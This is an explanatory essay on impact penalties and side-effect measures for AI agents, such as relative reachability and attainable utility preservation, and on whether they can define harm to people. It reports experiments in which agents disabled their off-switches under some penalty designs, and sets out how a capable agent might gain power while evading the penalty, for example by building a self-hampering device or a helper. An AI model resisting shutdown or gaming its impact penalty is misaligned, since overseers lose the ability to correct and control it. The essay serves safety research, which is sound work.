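# Impact penalties and side-effect measures for AI agents as definitions of harm to people

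## Side effects, impact penalties and the question of harm

An impact penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes the world in ways its task did not call for. AI safety researchers developed such penalties in the 2010s to deal with these changes, which are known as side effects. The penalties are attractive because the designer can supply one general measure of change instead of a list of forbidden acts. Since the changes people would most like a machine to avoid include injuries to people, the same measures have also become candidates for a definition of harm that a machine could compute without first being told what people value.

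### The vase that the task left out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of open research problems by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives the standard example of a side effect. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. A vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, which is correct behaviour under its reward, because going round takes time and breaking the vase carries no penalty.

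A penalty for breaking the vase would protect only the vase. The robot could also short out the room's electrical sockets or damage its walls, and the designer would have to anticipate each of these. Amodei and colleagues attribute the problem to the form of the objective. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives every other aspect zero weight, so the agent will cause a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the designer's intended reward into two parts, one for the task and one for behavior in the environment regardless of the task. Designers more often get the environmental part wrong, since it has to cover everything that can happen outside the task.

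This complaint predates the vase example. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) described a software agent that was ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent and did so by deleting irreplaceable files. They asked how to formalise "harm" and proposed two kinds of constraint, both of which protect only conditions that someone has written down. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent from ever making a stated condition false, even under direct orders. A "restore" constraint requires the agent to make the condition true again by the end, unless that conflicts with its orders.

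In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) showed how the list of prohibitions grows as agents become more capable. The goal "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing the patient, so the designer bans killing. The designer then bans imprisoning people, and then causing a loss of happiness or of perceived liberty. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed replacing the list with a general requirement that the agent change little.

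Amodei and colleagues justify penalizing change as such by reasoning that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. This argument is about the average case, and it is persuasive for the arrangement of furniture but much weaker where the present state is bad for somebody, such as a patient in pain.

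Most agents now in use are language models with access to tools, and side effects remain a problem for them. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals, a harm the task never mentions. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied the unwanted changes these agents make mostly when evaluating finished models, and less during training.

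### Reward minus a penalty

The formal setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step the world is in some state, the situation as the model describes it. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. If the agent follows the best possible policy for some goal, that total is the goal's attainable utility.

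Most impact penalties fit one formula, which Lindner and colleagues write in this way:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and R_spec is the reward that the designer specified. The deviation measure d gives the distance between sₜ and the baseline state bₜ, and the weight λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein had used the same form, U = u − μR. As a precaution, they put an upper limit on the task term u but none on the penalty R, so that a large enough impact outweighs any success at the task.

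*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. An agent walking from one point to another can avoid the vase by taking a few extra steps, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban on all irreversible acts would also rule out making the omelette.

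An example with invented numbers shows how a penalty can prevent an agent from breaking a vase but still let it break eggs for an omelette. Suppose that finishing either task gives a reward of 50, each step subtracts 1, going around the vase takes two extra steps, and either breakage counts once as a deviation of 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the detour is worthwhile at any weight above 10, because the penalty for breaking the vase then exceeds the 2 lost to the extra steps. The omelette is still worth making at any weight below 250.

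The deviation is the same for the eggs and the vase, and only the reward at stake differs. If the way round the vase took thirty steps, a weight of 100 would no longer protect it, since breaking it would lower the agent's score by 20 and going round it would lower the score by 30. An agent will accept the penalty when avoiding it would lose more reward. The calculation would be the same if a person's foot were in the vase's place and harming it counted as the same deviation.

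The penalty's weight therefore matters a great deal, because too low a weight gives little protection and too high a weight leaves the agent idle. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, loosely interpret the weight as how strongly the designer suspects that the specified reward is wrong. Lindner and colleagues add that the usual method, which is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, is unsafe because a single reduction may turn an idle agent into a dangerous one.

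Three baselines recur in the literature:

- **Starting state:** the state of the world when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Each of them gives the wrong result in some situations, and the choice matters a good deal when comparing a person's condition. The deviation measure is also hard to choose. The simplest candidate, a distance between two descriptions of the world, depends heavily on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which counts as constant under one description and as constantly changing under another. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, retell a case in which an AI's actions put the Earth very slightly off balance, which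 shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means mass displaced, killing every human being would count as a far smaller impact than this.

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to get around this by choosing millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Their penalty is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of values. An agent that seized control of the world would almost certainly change some of those probabilities, but it could break one person's arm without changing any of them, unless one of the variables happened to track that arm.

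Later measures compare the agent's options instead of descriptions. Relative reachability is based on which states the agent can still reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) on how well the agent could still achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue and which are used only to measure impact.

### Making an agent cautious and saying what harm is

An impact measure can be used to make an agent cautious, so that fewer bad things happen around it, or to define what harm to a person consists in. A definition has to meet a stricter standard. A measure used for caution can err on the side of false alarms, though the agent loses some performance. It can also register an injury only through some accompanying change, such as an overturned chair, because the agent still has a reason to keep away. Used as a definition, the same measure would wrongly count harmless events as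 injuries, and when it correctly detected an injury through the chair, it would not show how badly the person fared.

*Conservative Agency* is concerned with caution. Turner and colleagues picture designers who write a reward, watch the agent, correct the reward and repeat. The penalty is meant to keep early mistakes from making later correction pointless. Their example is a factory robot, and they list broken equipment and injured workers together as mistakes to avoid. In their experiments, set in small grid worlds, an agent loses 2 points on a score hidden from it if it bumps into a pacing human, and the same number if it wedges a crate into a corner. This is a sensible way to test caution, but *Conservative Agency* does not offer the score as a scale of harm, and using it as one would put bumping into the human on a par with wedging the crate.

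On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan asked Turner why AUP measures what a robot can no longer do after it breaks a vase, when the owner is the one who can no longer put the vase on the table. Turner replied that convenience was a big part of the reason, since a human's range of possible actions is hard to quantify. He also argued that people's prospects can fall only so far as long as they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. He granted that this assumes the robot's abilities track the person's, which is not always true.

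Others have since made Filan's point in print. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that reachability and attainable-utility measures are defined from the agent's perspective and do not measure human capability. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. Defenders can reply that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too, which is how *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains the idea behind AUP. This is a good reason to use AUP to restrain an agent, but the correlation may not hold for a particular person, so it is a poor reason to treat AUP as a measure of how that person is affected.

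Lindner and colleagues give an example in which a penalty can make an AI system cautious without measuring harm. The system runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for production and incurs a penalty on the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others give off poison. The system will favour whichever reaction yields the most product for the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic. A very high penalty weight shuts the plant, which keeps the neighbours safe. But at every weight, the measure treats a kilogram of oxygen and a kilogram of poison as equal.

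Caution can make today's agents less helpful as well. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents received requests for favours, some of them traps that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on damaging favours cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success of those asking fell by the same amount. The experimenters had already decided what counted as damage to the absent team, so the penalty relied on a definition of harm rather than providing one.

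None of this contradicts the field's original aims. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a value against which to judge performance. Amodei and colleagues had called avoiding side effects a proxy for what ultimately matters, which is not harming the interests of others. They wrote that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

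### What a definition of harm has to supply

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) sets out the questions that a usable definition of harm must answer. Did an agent's action cause harm, and if so, how much? How much harm should we expect from an action before taking it? How can we find actions that balance expected harms and benefits?

The first of these requires both a verdict on whether an action is harmful and a measure of how much harm it does. With only a verdict, an agent that had to cause either a bruise or a fracture would have no basis for preferring the bruise. A definition for machines must also be applied before the agent acts, whereas a court can wait for the medical evidence. The agent has only its predictions, so the definition must convert them into an expected amount of harm.

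The definition must also cover psychological injury as well as bodily injury, but the penalty formula can miss it because the deviation depends only on states. If the model's states record where a person is standing but not whether that person is frightened, an encounter that terrified someone will receive the same penalty as one that did not, provided the two are the same in everything the model records. This holds for any baseline and any deviation measure. Adding fear to the state description solves the problem only if the deviation measure also gives it some weight.

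Giving weight to fear or pain means telling the machine something about what matters to people. Impact penalties were meant to make such instruction unnecessary, which was Armstrong and Levinstein's hope for low impact. Lindner and colleagues conclude that current deviation measures still need some notion of an impact's value for the agent to perform satisfactorily.

Four views of harm are attempts to meet these demands. The first is that an act is harmful to the extent that it changes the agent's own options, a change that reachability and attainable-utility penalties already compute. The second is that harm is a loss of a person's power to reach goals. Heitzig and Potham score this power by how many possible goals the person can attain and how reliably. The third, the counterfactual view, is that an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under some default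 action. Richens and colleagues gave this view a mathematical form. The fourth uses no general formula and lists the injuries one by one, much as Weld and Etzioni's constraints listed the files.

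## Penalties on changes in the machine's own options

A designer who cannot describe what people value can still measure what a machine can do. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer bring about a future with the vase whole, and an agent that seizes a factory can bring about many futures it could not before. Turner's essay series *Reframing Impact* makes the boldest case for penalizing such changes. It presents an impact measure as perhaps the first safeguard that could stop a powerful agent with a flawed goal from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective".

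### The world with and without the machine

Armstrong and Levinstein did not settle on one definition of the penalty R in their formula U = u − μR, and much of their paper discusses candidates. Each candidate compares the world in which the AI runs with the world in which it never starts. To give the world without the AI a nonzero probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI estimates what the future looks like if the signal arrives (X) and if it does not (¬X), and R penalizes the difference.

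The comparison uses probabilities because every action changes the physical world in countless small ways. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, changes the result. They would not count this as high impact, since many other small things could also have changed it. The penalty applies only to changes that the AI's presence makes predictable in advance. The AI would therefore receive no penalty for an injury it had no means of foreseeing.

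One of their candidates is a forerunner of AUP:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible world, and S is a collection of other facts about the world. The penalty is the largest change that turning the AI on makes to the expected value of any u′ in a large set. If one of these functions counted the injured people in a city, an AI that raised the expected count from 100 to 130 would get a penalty of at least 30. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest filling the set with rough versions of everything people may care about, and adding many other functions in case of loopholes. A person or a very capable machine has to supply the plausible functions, but nobody has to decide which one is right.

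Another proposed measure of impact is how much data about the future an observer would need to tell whether the AI had been turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate it with a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives, and who probably had very little impact. The measure works reasonably well for detecting machines that change the world, but it fails as a test for harm because an agent could hurt somebody badly and leave no trace fifty years later.

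### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state four steps away has 0.66. If the best route works only half the time and otherwise strands the agent, these figures halve. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0. Setting γ to 1 removes the effect of speed, so that only the chance of ever arriving counts.

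The simplest penalty built from this is 1 − reach(sₜ; bₜ), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. After breaking one vase, the agent would lose nothing more by breaking ninety-nine others. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over all states:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(reach(bₜ; s) − reach(sₜ; s), 0)

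|S| is now the number of states, and taking the maximum with 0 discards any gains.

Suppose a room has ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1. A robot has to push a crate out of its way. If it pushes the crate sideways, it ends up on the far side and can never restore the exact starting arrangement, so it can no longer reach one of the ten states. If it pushes the crate into a corner, it can no longer reach four. The simple penalty is 1 in both cases. The relative reachability penalty is 0.1 for the sideways push and 0.4 for the corner push. With a weight of 10, the corner penalty is 3 points larger, so the sideways push is still better if it takes two extra steps at 1 point each.

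Krakovna and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a small grid world, with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and -1 for each move. They scaled the results so that 0 meant the crate ended up in the corner and 1 meant the agent took the safe route. The simple penalty scored 0 with every baseline they tried, while relative reachability scored close to 1.

The average weights every state equally, so a state in which a child is safe counts no more than one in which a crate stands by the wall. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna added that the measure could also reflect preferences in how it represents the world. Krakovna was unsure whether such a measure would be easier to build than a general account of human values, but thought it might be easier to interpret, because the part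 of the reward that encourages low impact would be explicit.

### Attainable utility preservation

Reaching a given state is only one of the things an agent may be able to do. AUP covers the rest with its auxiliary goals. Its basic quantity is the Q-value. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent first takes action a in state s. Turner and colleagues compare this with the Q-value of doing nothing, written ∅:

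PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task. The division is there because the size of a Q-value is arbitrary. Otherwise, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing what the agent can do.

For example, an agent might have three auxiliary goals whose Q-values are 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and 7, 6 and 5 after pushing a crate into a corner. The absolute changes are 3, 0 and 1, so the penalty is 4. The scale is the sum of the do-nothing values, 20, which makes the ratio 0.2. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.134 from its reward for that step.

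The scaling also makes the weight easier to interpret. In the grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. It can then achieve nothing further, so all the auxiliary Q-values drop to zero and the ratio is 1. With a weight of λ, a reward of 1 for finishing therefore shrinks to 1 − λ. At a weight of 0.67 the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing, and above 1 it never finishes.

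Turner and colleagues expect the penalty to protect the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal even if that goal is not among the auxiliary ones, because abilities to pursue different goals tend to change together. For example, someone who goes hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly, and a broken machine hinders the production of many kinds of widget.

Even so, an agent can violate a goal and remain fully able to serve it afterward. If the correct goal includes keeping factory workers unhurt, an agent that has injured one of them may still be just as able to protect all of them from then on.

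### Counting losses, or losses and gains

Krakovna and colleagues place both measures in one family, which they call value-difference measures:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(bₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ(s) is how much of it the agent can attain from state s, wₓ is a weight, and f turns the difference into a penalty. For relative reachability, the sources of value are the states, and f counts only losses. For AUP, they are the auxiliary goals, and f takes the absolute value, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. If the designer gives AUP one goal per state, each rewarding the agent once for reaching that state, the two measures differ only in f. A designer can also swap the two versions of f, penalizing gains in reachability or ignoring gains in attainable utility.

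A measure that adds up separate differences can show a change even when the total stays the same. Suppose an agent can reach seven of ten states, and an action closes off three of them but opens the other three. The measure is 0.3 if it counts only losses and 0.6 if it also counts gains, although the agent can still reach seven states. A penalty on any fall in the agent's empowerment could miss such an exchange. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which might leave its empowerment unchanged.

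The reason to penalize an agent for gains in what it can achieve is to keep it from disabling its off-switch. Suppose its designers will shut it down unless it disables the switch. Compared with doing nothing, disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent can achieve and takes nothing away, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize it. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with inaction as the baseline, agents using either relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty also counted gains.

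Krakovna and colleagues also point out that penalizing gains can discourage the agent from making desirable changes. A robot that clears a blocked fire exit opens new routes for itself as well as for everyone else. The formula treats an off-switch the same as a fault that happens to stop the machine, since removing either one increases the agent's options by the same amount. If the absolute version is used as a definition of harm, clearing the exit and blocking it can, oddly, score the same.

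### Gridworld tests with random goals

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small levels. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt that would destroy it, and blocking a pallet on its way to a human. The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. It learned the Q-values over 6,000 practice episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The penalty weight was 0.67 and the discount factor was 0.996.

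| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP comparing one step | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP comparing nine steps | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed the vase level because its inaction baseline rewarded the agent for undoing its own rescue of the vase. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring attainable utility instead of reachability.

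One-step AUP fails on the off-switch because its comparison is too short. Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for each step the agent is running. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The nine-step version has the idle agent stay idle until the shutdown happens, so it measures the full difference.

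The most surprising finding is that five random goals were enough, even though they contained no information about crates or humans. If the agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve another, the experimenters should have needed an enormous number of random goals before drawing one that resembled "have no side effects". Turner and colleagues take the result as support for their premise that these abilities rise and fall together.

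AUP passed the level with the pacing human because it penalizes changes in how well the agent could satisfy a set of random goals. Contact removes the human from the grid, so the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the human, and the goals that gave those states high values become harder to satisfy. This reason has little to do with people, and it applies to the crate as well. AUP would not have penalized a blow that left the human hurt but still pacing.

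Human judgment also entered these experiments through the choice of the penalty's weight. In their own tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept the one with the best performance score. The agent never saw this score, which recorded whether it had behaved safely. This is a fair way to measure a penalty's best performance, but outside the laboratory, a designer who had such a score could have used it as the reward.

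### SafeLife

Tests in grid worlds with a few dozen states don't show whether the method works in larger environments. Relative reachability in its exact form needs a value for every pair of states, so a billion states would require a billion billion values. AUP needs only one set of Q-values per auxiliary goal, but random goals like those used in grid worlds would take far too long to learn in a space that large. Wainwright and Eckersley offered a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and noted that both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

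SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many live neighbours it has. A small disturbance can spread and destroy a pattern some distance away. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

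Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP on SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moves at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learns to compress each view of the grid into one number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. The agent spends the next million steps learning the Q-values for that reward. It then trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps, without being told anything about green cells, while the penalty weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

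The experiments compared AUP with a baseline, the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On the simplest building task, AUP caused 27.8 per cent of the baseline's side effects and earned slightly more reward. With more green cells on the grid, it caused 63 per cent of the side effects and earned less reward. On the removal task, AUP cut side effects by only a quarter. It did best on the most chaotic task, in which new cells appear at random, earning 111 per cent of the baseline's reward with 39 per cent of its side effects.

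A cruder penalty, on the number of cells that differ from the start, protected green cells better than AUP in the removal task and in the crowded building task, where little moves on its own. However, the agent earned less reward under this penalty, and usually none in the chaotic task. This suggests that measuring options helps more by leaving the agent free to do its job than by preventing more damage.

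Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain some of their results. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, although more goals had helped in the grid worlds. At higher penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. They also evaluated the main agents in the same environments they had trained them in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments.

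They proved that if the agent can get from one state to another and back, each way within k steps, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in attainable utility between the two states by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With their discount factor of 0.97, a change that the agent can undo in two steps alters any such goal's attainable utility by at most 1.97, out of a possible 33.3. AUP therefore penalizes easily reversible changes only slightly. A designer wants this when a robot moves crates, but a robot that locks a person in a room and can unlock the door in two steps would also receive a very small penalty, however long it left the door shut.

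Another gap, Turner and colleagues warn, is that an agent's effects on remote parts of the world may not show up in its auxiliary Q-values. A broken vase in the same room interferes with the agent's own possible projects, but a broken vase or harm to people in another city may not.

### Replacing attainable utility with scores

Q-values are costly to learn even in SafeLife, and for a language model that writes code or sends messages there is rarely a well-defined set of states from which to learn them. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati replaced them with arbitrary scores in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In their method, a primary agent gives each available action a a utility U(s, a). Several overseers, which may be weaker models or simple rules, give the same action scores qᵢ(s, a). The designer names a cautious action a₀ as the baseline, and the system takes the action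 with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The weight λₜ changes as the system runs. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, which records whether something undesirable happened, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the rate of undesirable outcomes that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If both are 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a step with no violation lowers it by 0.01. Nine such steps cancel one full violation, which holds the long-run rate at one in ten.

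Overman and Bayati proved that after t steps the average loss exceeds α by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers always score every other action at least slightly differently from it. The guarantee addresses a weakness of earlier penalties, whose designers had to guess how heavily to weight the penalty.

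The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that let the player deceive, steal from and injure other characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the moves, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm prevention, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the unpenalized agent had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10 per cent, violations fell to 10.9 per cent and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 5 per cent, violations fell to 6.2 per cent and the reward to 39.5. In a second game, a target of 10 per cent cut violations from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent and kept 76 per cent of the reward. In a separate code-review experiment, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed near its target.

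Overman and Bayati also compared their calibrated method with AUP at a fixed weight, on a grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly equal violation rates of about 23 per cent, the calibrated agent earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight agent. In a single summer run, the calibrated agent had a harm count of 61, compared with 88 for the fixed-weight agent. In winter its harm count was higher, at 55 compared with 19, and it visited 36 cells while the fixed-weight agent visited 19. Overman and Bayati defend the winter result as the correct trade-off because each cell held fewer animals and the extra exploration earned more reward.

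That defence shows how far the method has moved from measuring harm. A target rate acts as a budget for violations. The weight falls after every step without a violation, so in safe conditions the agent acts less and less cautiously until violations return. In the seasonal grid, the loss was also the same whether a step harmed one animal or several. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

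The method also relies on human values, contrary to the original hope. One overseer explicitly scores harm prevention, and the loss in the games depends on a list of 13 kinds of violation that includes physical and emotional harm. The method keeps only AUP's sum of absolute differences, which suits the new scores poorly. If the baseline action scores 6 for harm prevention, an action that scores 9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 3. Penalizing gains in the machine's power makes sense, but the overseer was meant to encourage gains in harm prevention.

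### From the machine's power to people's safety

Experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife show agents leaving certain objects alone. The larger claim, that penalizing changes in the machine's options protects people, depends on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture in *Reframing Impact*. The conjecture is that when a goal conflicts with what people want, the best way to pursue it tends to be catastrophic because the agent has an incentive to gain power.

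Turner defines a catastrophe as something that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want. The argument has two premises. The first is that no catastrophe has occurred as long as people keep control over the future, because they can still make it go reasonably well. The second is that, unless a machine wants to hurt people as an end in itself, it has reason to take control from them only because control helps it reach its own goal. If both hold, a machine with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and its designers can remove the incentive to gain power without knowing what people value.

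The link between power and AUP is partly arithmetic. If an agent's power is defined as its average attainable utility over a wide range of goals, the change in its power is the average of the changes for each goal. AUP penalizes the average size of those changes, regardless of sign, which is never smaller than the change in power. For example, if attainable utility for three goals changes by +5, +3 and −2, power rises by 2 and the average size of the changes is 3.3. An agent therefore cannot gain much power in this sense without a large penalty, if the auxiliary goals are a fair sample.

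The idea that agents seek power also has some mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and four co-authors, proves that in certain formal environments most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and argues that they affect Turner's. The theorems are about optimal policies in a mathematical model, so it takes a further step to get from them to the conjecture about real machines among real people. Turner has since come to regard it as a misconception that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal, which weakens that step.

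So far, only argument supports the conjecture. The gridworld and SafeLife experiments do not test it, because neither setting contains people with plans whom the agent could overpower. The conjecture also allows for exceptions, since it describes only what tends to happen. For example, an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory might let one escape and cause a pandemic. It would gain no power by doing so, and if its work could continue, its ability to pursue its goal might hardly change.

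A capable agent might also gain power without incurring the penalty. It could build a device that hampers it whenever it starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. Its measured ability to achieve those goals would stay level while its ability to achieve its real goal increased greatly. Turner tried to prevent this by using the agent's real goal as the auxiliary one, which penalizes the agent for becoming better at its own task. An agent can evade that version too, by building a powerful helper that pursues the goal for it and restrains the agent, which keeps the measured change small.

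Even if someone closed every loophole and proved the conjecture, the penalty would protect people only from catastrophe. Turner's argument is about whether humanity keeps control of the future, and most injuries don't affect that. A delivery robot that breaks a bystander's wrist while going through a door takes no control from anyone, and its own options stay almost the same.

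## Harm as a loss of a person's power to reach goals

The robot has lost no options, but for several weeks the bystander with the broken wrist cannot carry shopping, type at their usual speed or lift a child. If harm is a loss of ability, a measure of harm has to track what the injured person can still do. Proposals for such a measure differ mainly in whether the machine needs information about what that person wants.

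### Why events matter to people

AUP penalizes changes in the machine's abilities, but Turner's essays explaining it begin with what matters to people. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) lists events that matter a lot to some and little to others. A traffic jam matters to commuters who are running late but hardly to anyone else. If the sun exploded, almost everyone on Earth would lose whatever they wanted from life, while an alien at a safe distance would lose nothing. People who had always expected the explosion would lose nothing by hearing that it was still coming, but news that it would not happen would matter a great deal to them.

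In the discussion of the next essay, *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner explains the feeling of impact as a change in "beliefs about how well we can get what we want". The amount of physical change matters little. Elsewhere in the series, Turner lists going blind, being locked in a room and having one's heart broken, all serious events that alter very few objects. Impact also depends on who is affected, so when the sea floods a forest, a deer's chances of survival fall and a fish's rise.

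One reader suspected that this was a tautology, and Turner agreed. Turner thought it worth saying anyway, because earlier writing on impact had discussed disruption of the environment and had hardly mentioned leaving people able to get what they want. Another reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose whole plan changes when a passenger names a destination, though one address is no better or worse than another. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but has not felt an impact in the relevant sense.

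A harder case is a distant planet that no observer can influence, where joy and suffering exactly cancel out. One reader felt that its destruction would still be a big deal, but Turner did not. To use Turner's account as a theory of harm, someone must first specify whose goals count, because the inhabitants lose everything they could have attained, while an observer may lose nothing.

The account also describes a feeling, and people can be harmed without feeling it. Someone who unknowingly swallows a slow poison has not changed any belief about the future. Turner notes in *The Gears of Impact* (posted as TurnTrout, 2019) that the theory relies on people having reasonable beliefs about what they will do. A definition of harm would have to use the actual loss instead of the believed one, so that the poison counts as harm as soon as the person swallows it.

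The machine would then need to know what the person wants, and which sense of "want" matters. Turner imagined losing the capacity to enjoy anything and thought this would be terrible but not the worst possible outcome, because people also care about things besides their own enjoyment. Losing the capacity to be motivated seemed to him more like losing the ability to plan and carry things through. A machine could avoid these questions by measuring what a person is able to bring about, whether or not the person wants it.

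### Replacing the word "harm"

In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published three laws for robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, share the aim of these laws but distrust the wording. They think a robot's sensors and body differ so much from a person's that even a common concept such as "harm" has no obvious counterpart in what the robot perceives. Even a robot that understood language as well as people do would have trouble, because people, including lawyers, disagree about what constitutes harm. Asimov's own robots also find loopholes in the laws.

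Language models have weakened the objection about understanding since 2017. Heitzig and Potham, for example, assume that systems built on these models already understand social norms. The objection about ambiguity still applies, because even a machine that knows every use of the word must choose one before it can compute anything.

Salge and Polani also think an emergency stop is too crude a safeguard, because shutting down a robot in the middle of a vital job can hurt someone, and some dangers require the robot to act. They propose that a robot should maintain people's empowerment while it does its main work. They present this as a heuristic that captures why people agree with Asimov's laws, and do not claim it is a complete ethics for robots.

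### Empowerment as channel capacity

In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information that a sender can get through it. Salge and Polani treat a person's action as the message and the person's later perception as what arrives at the other end:

Emp(r) = max I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | r)

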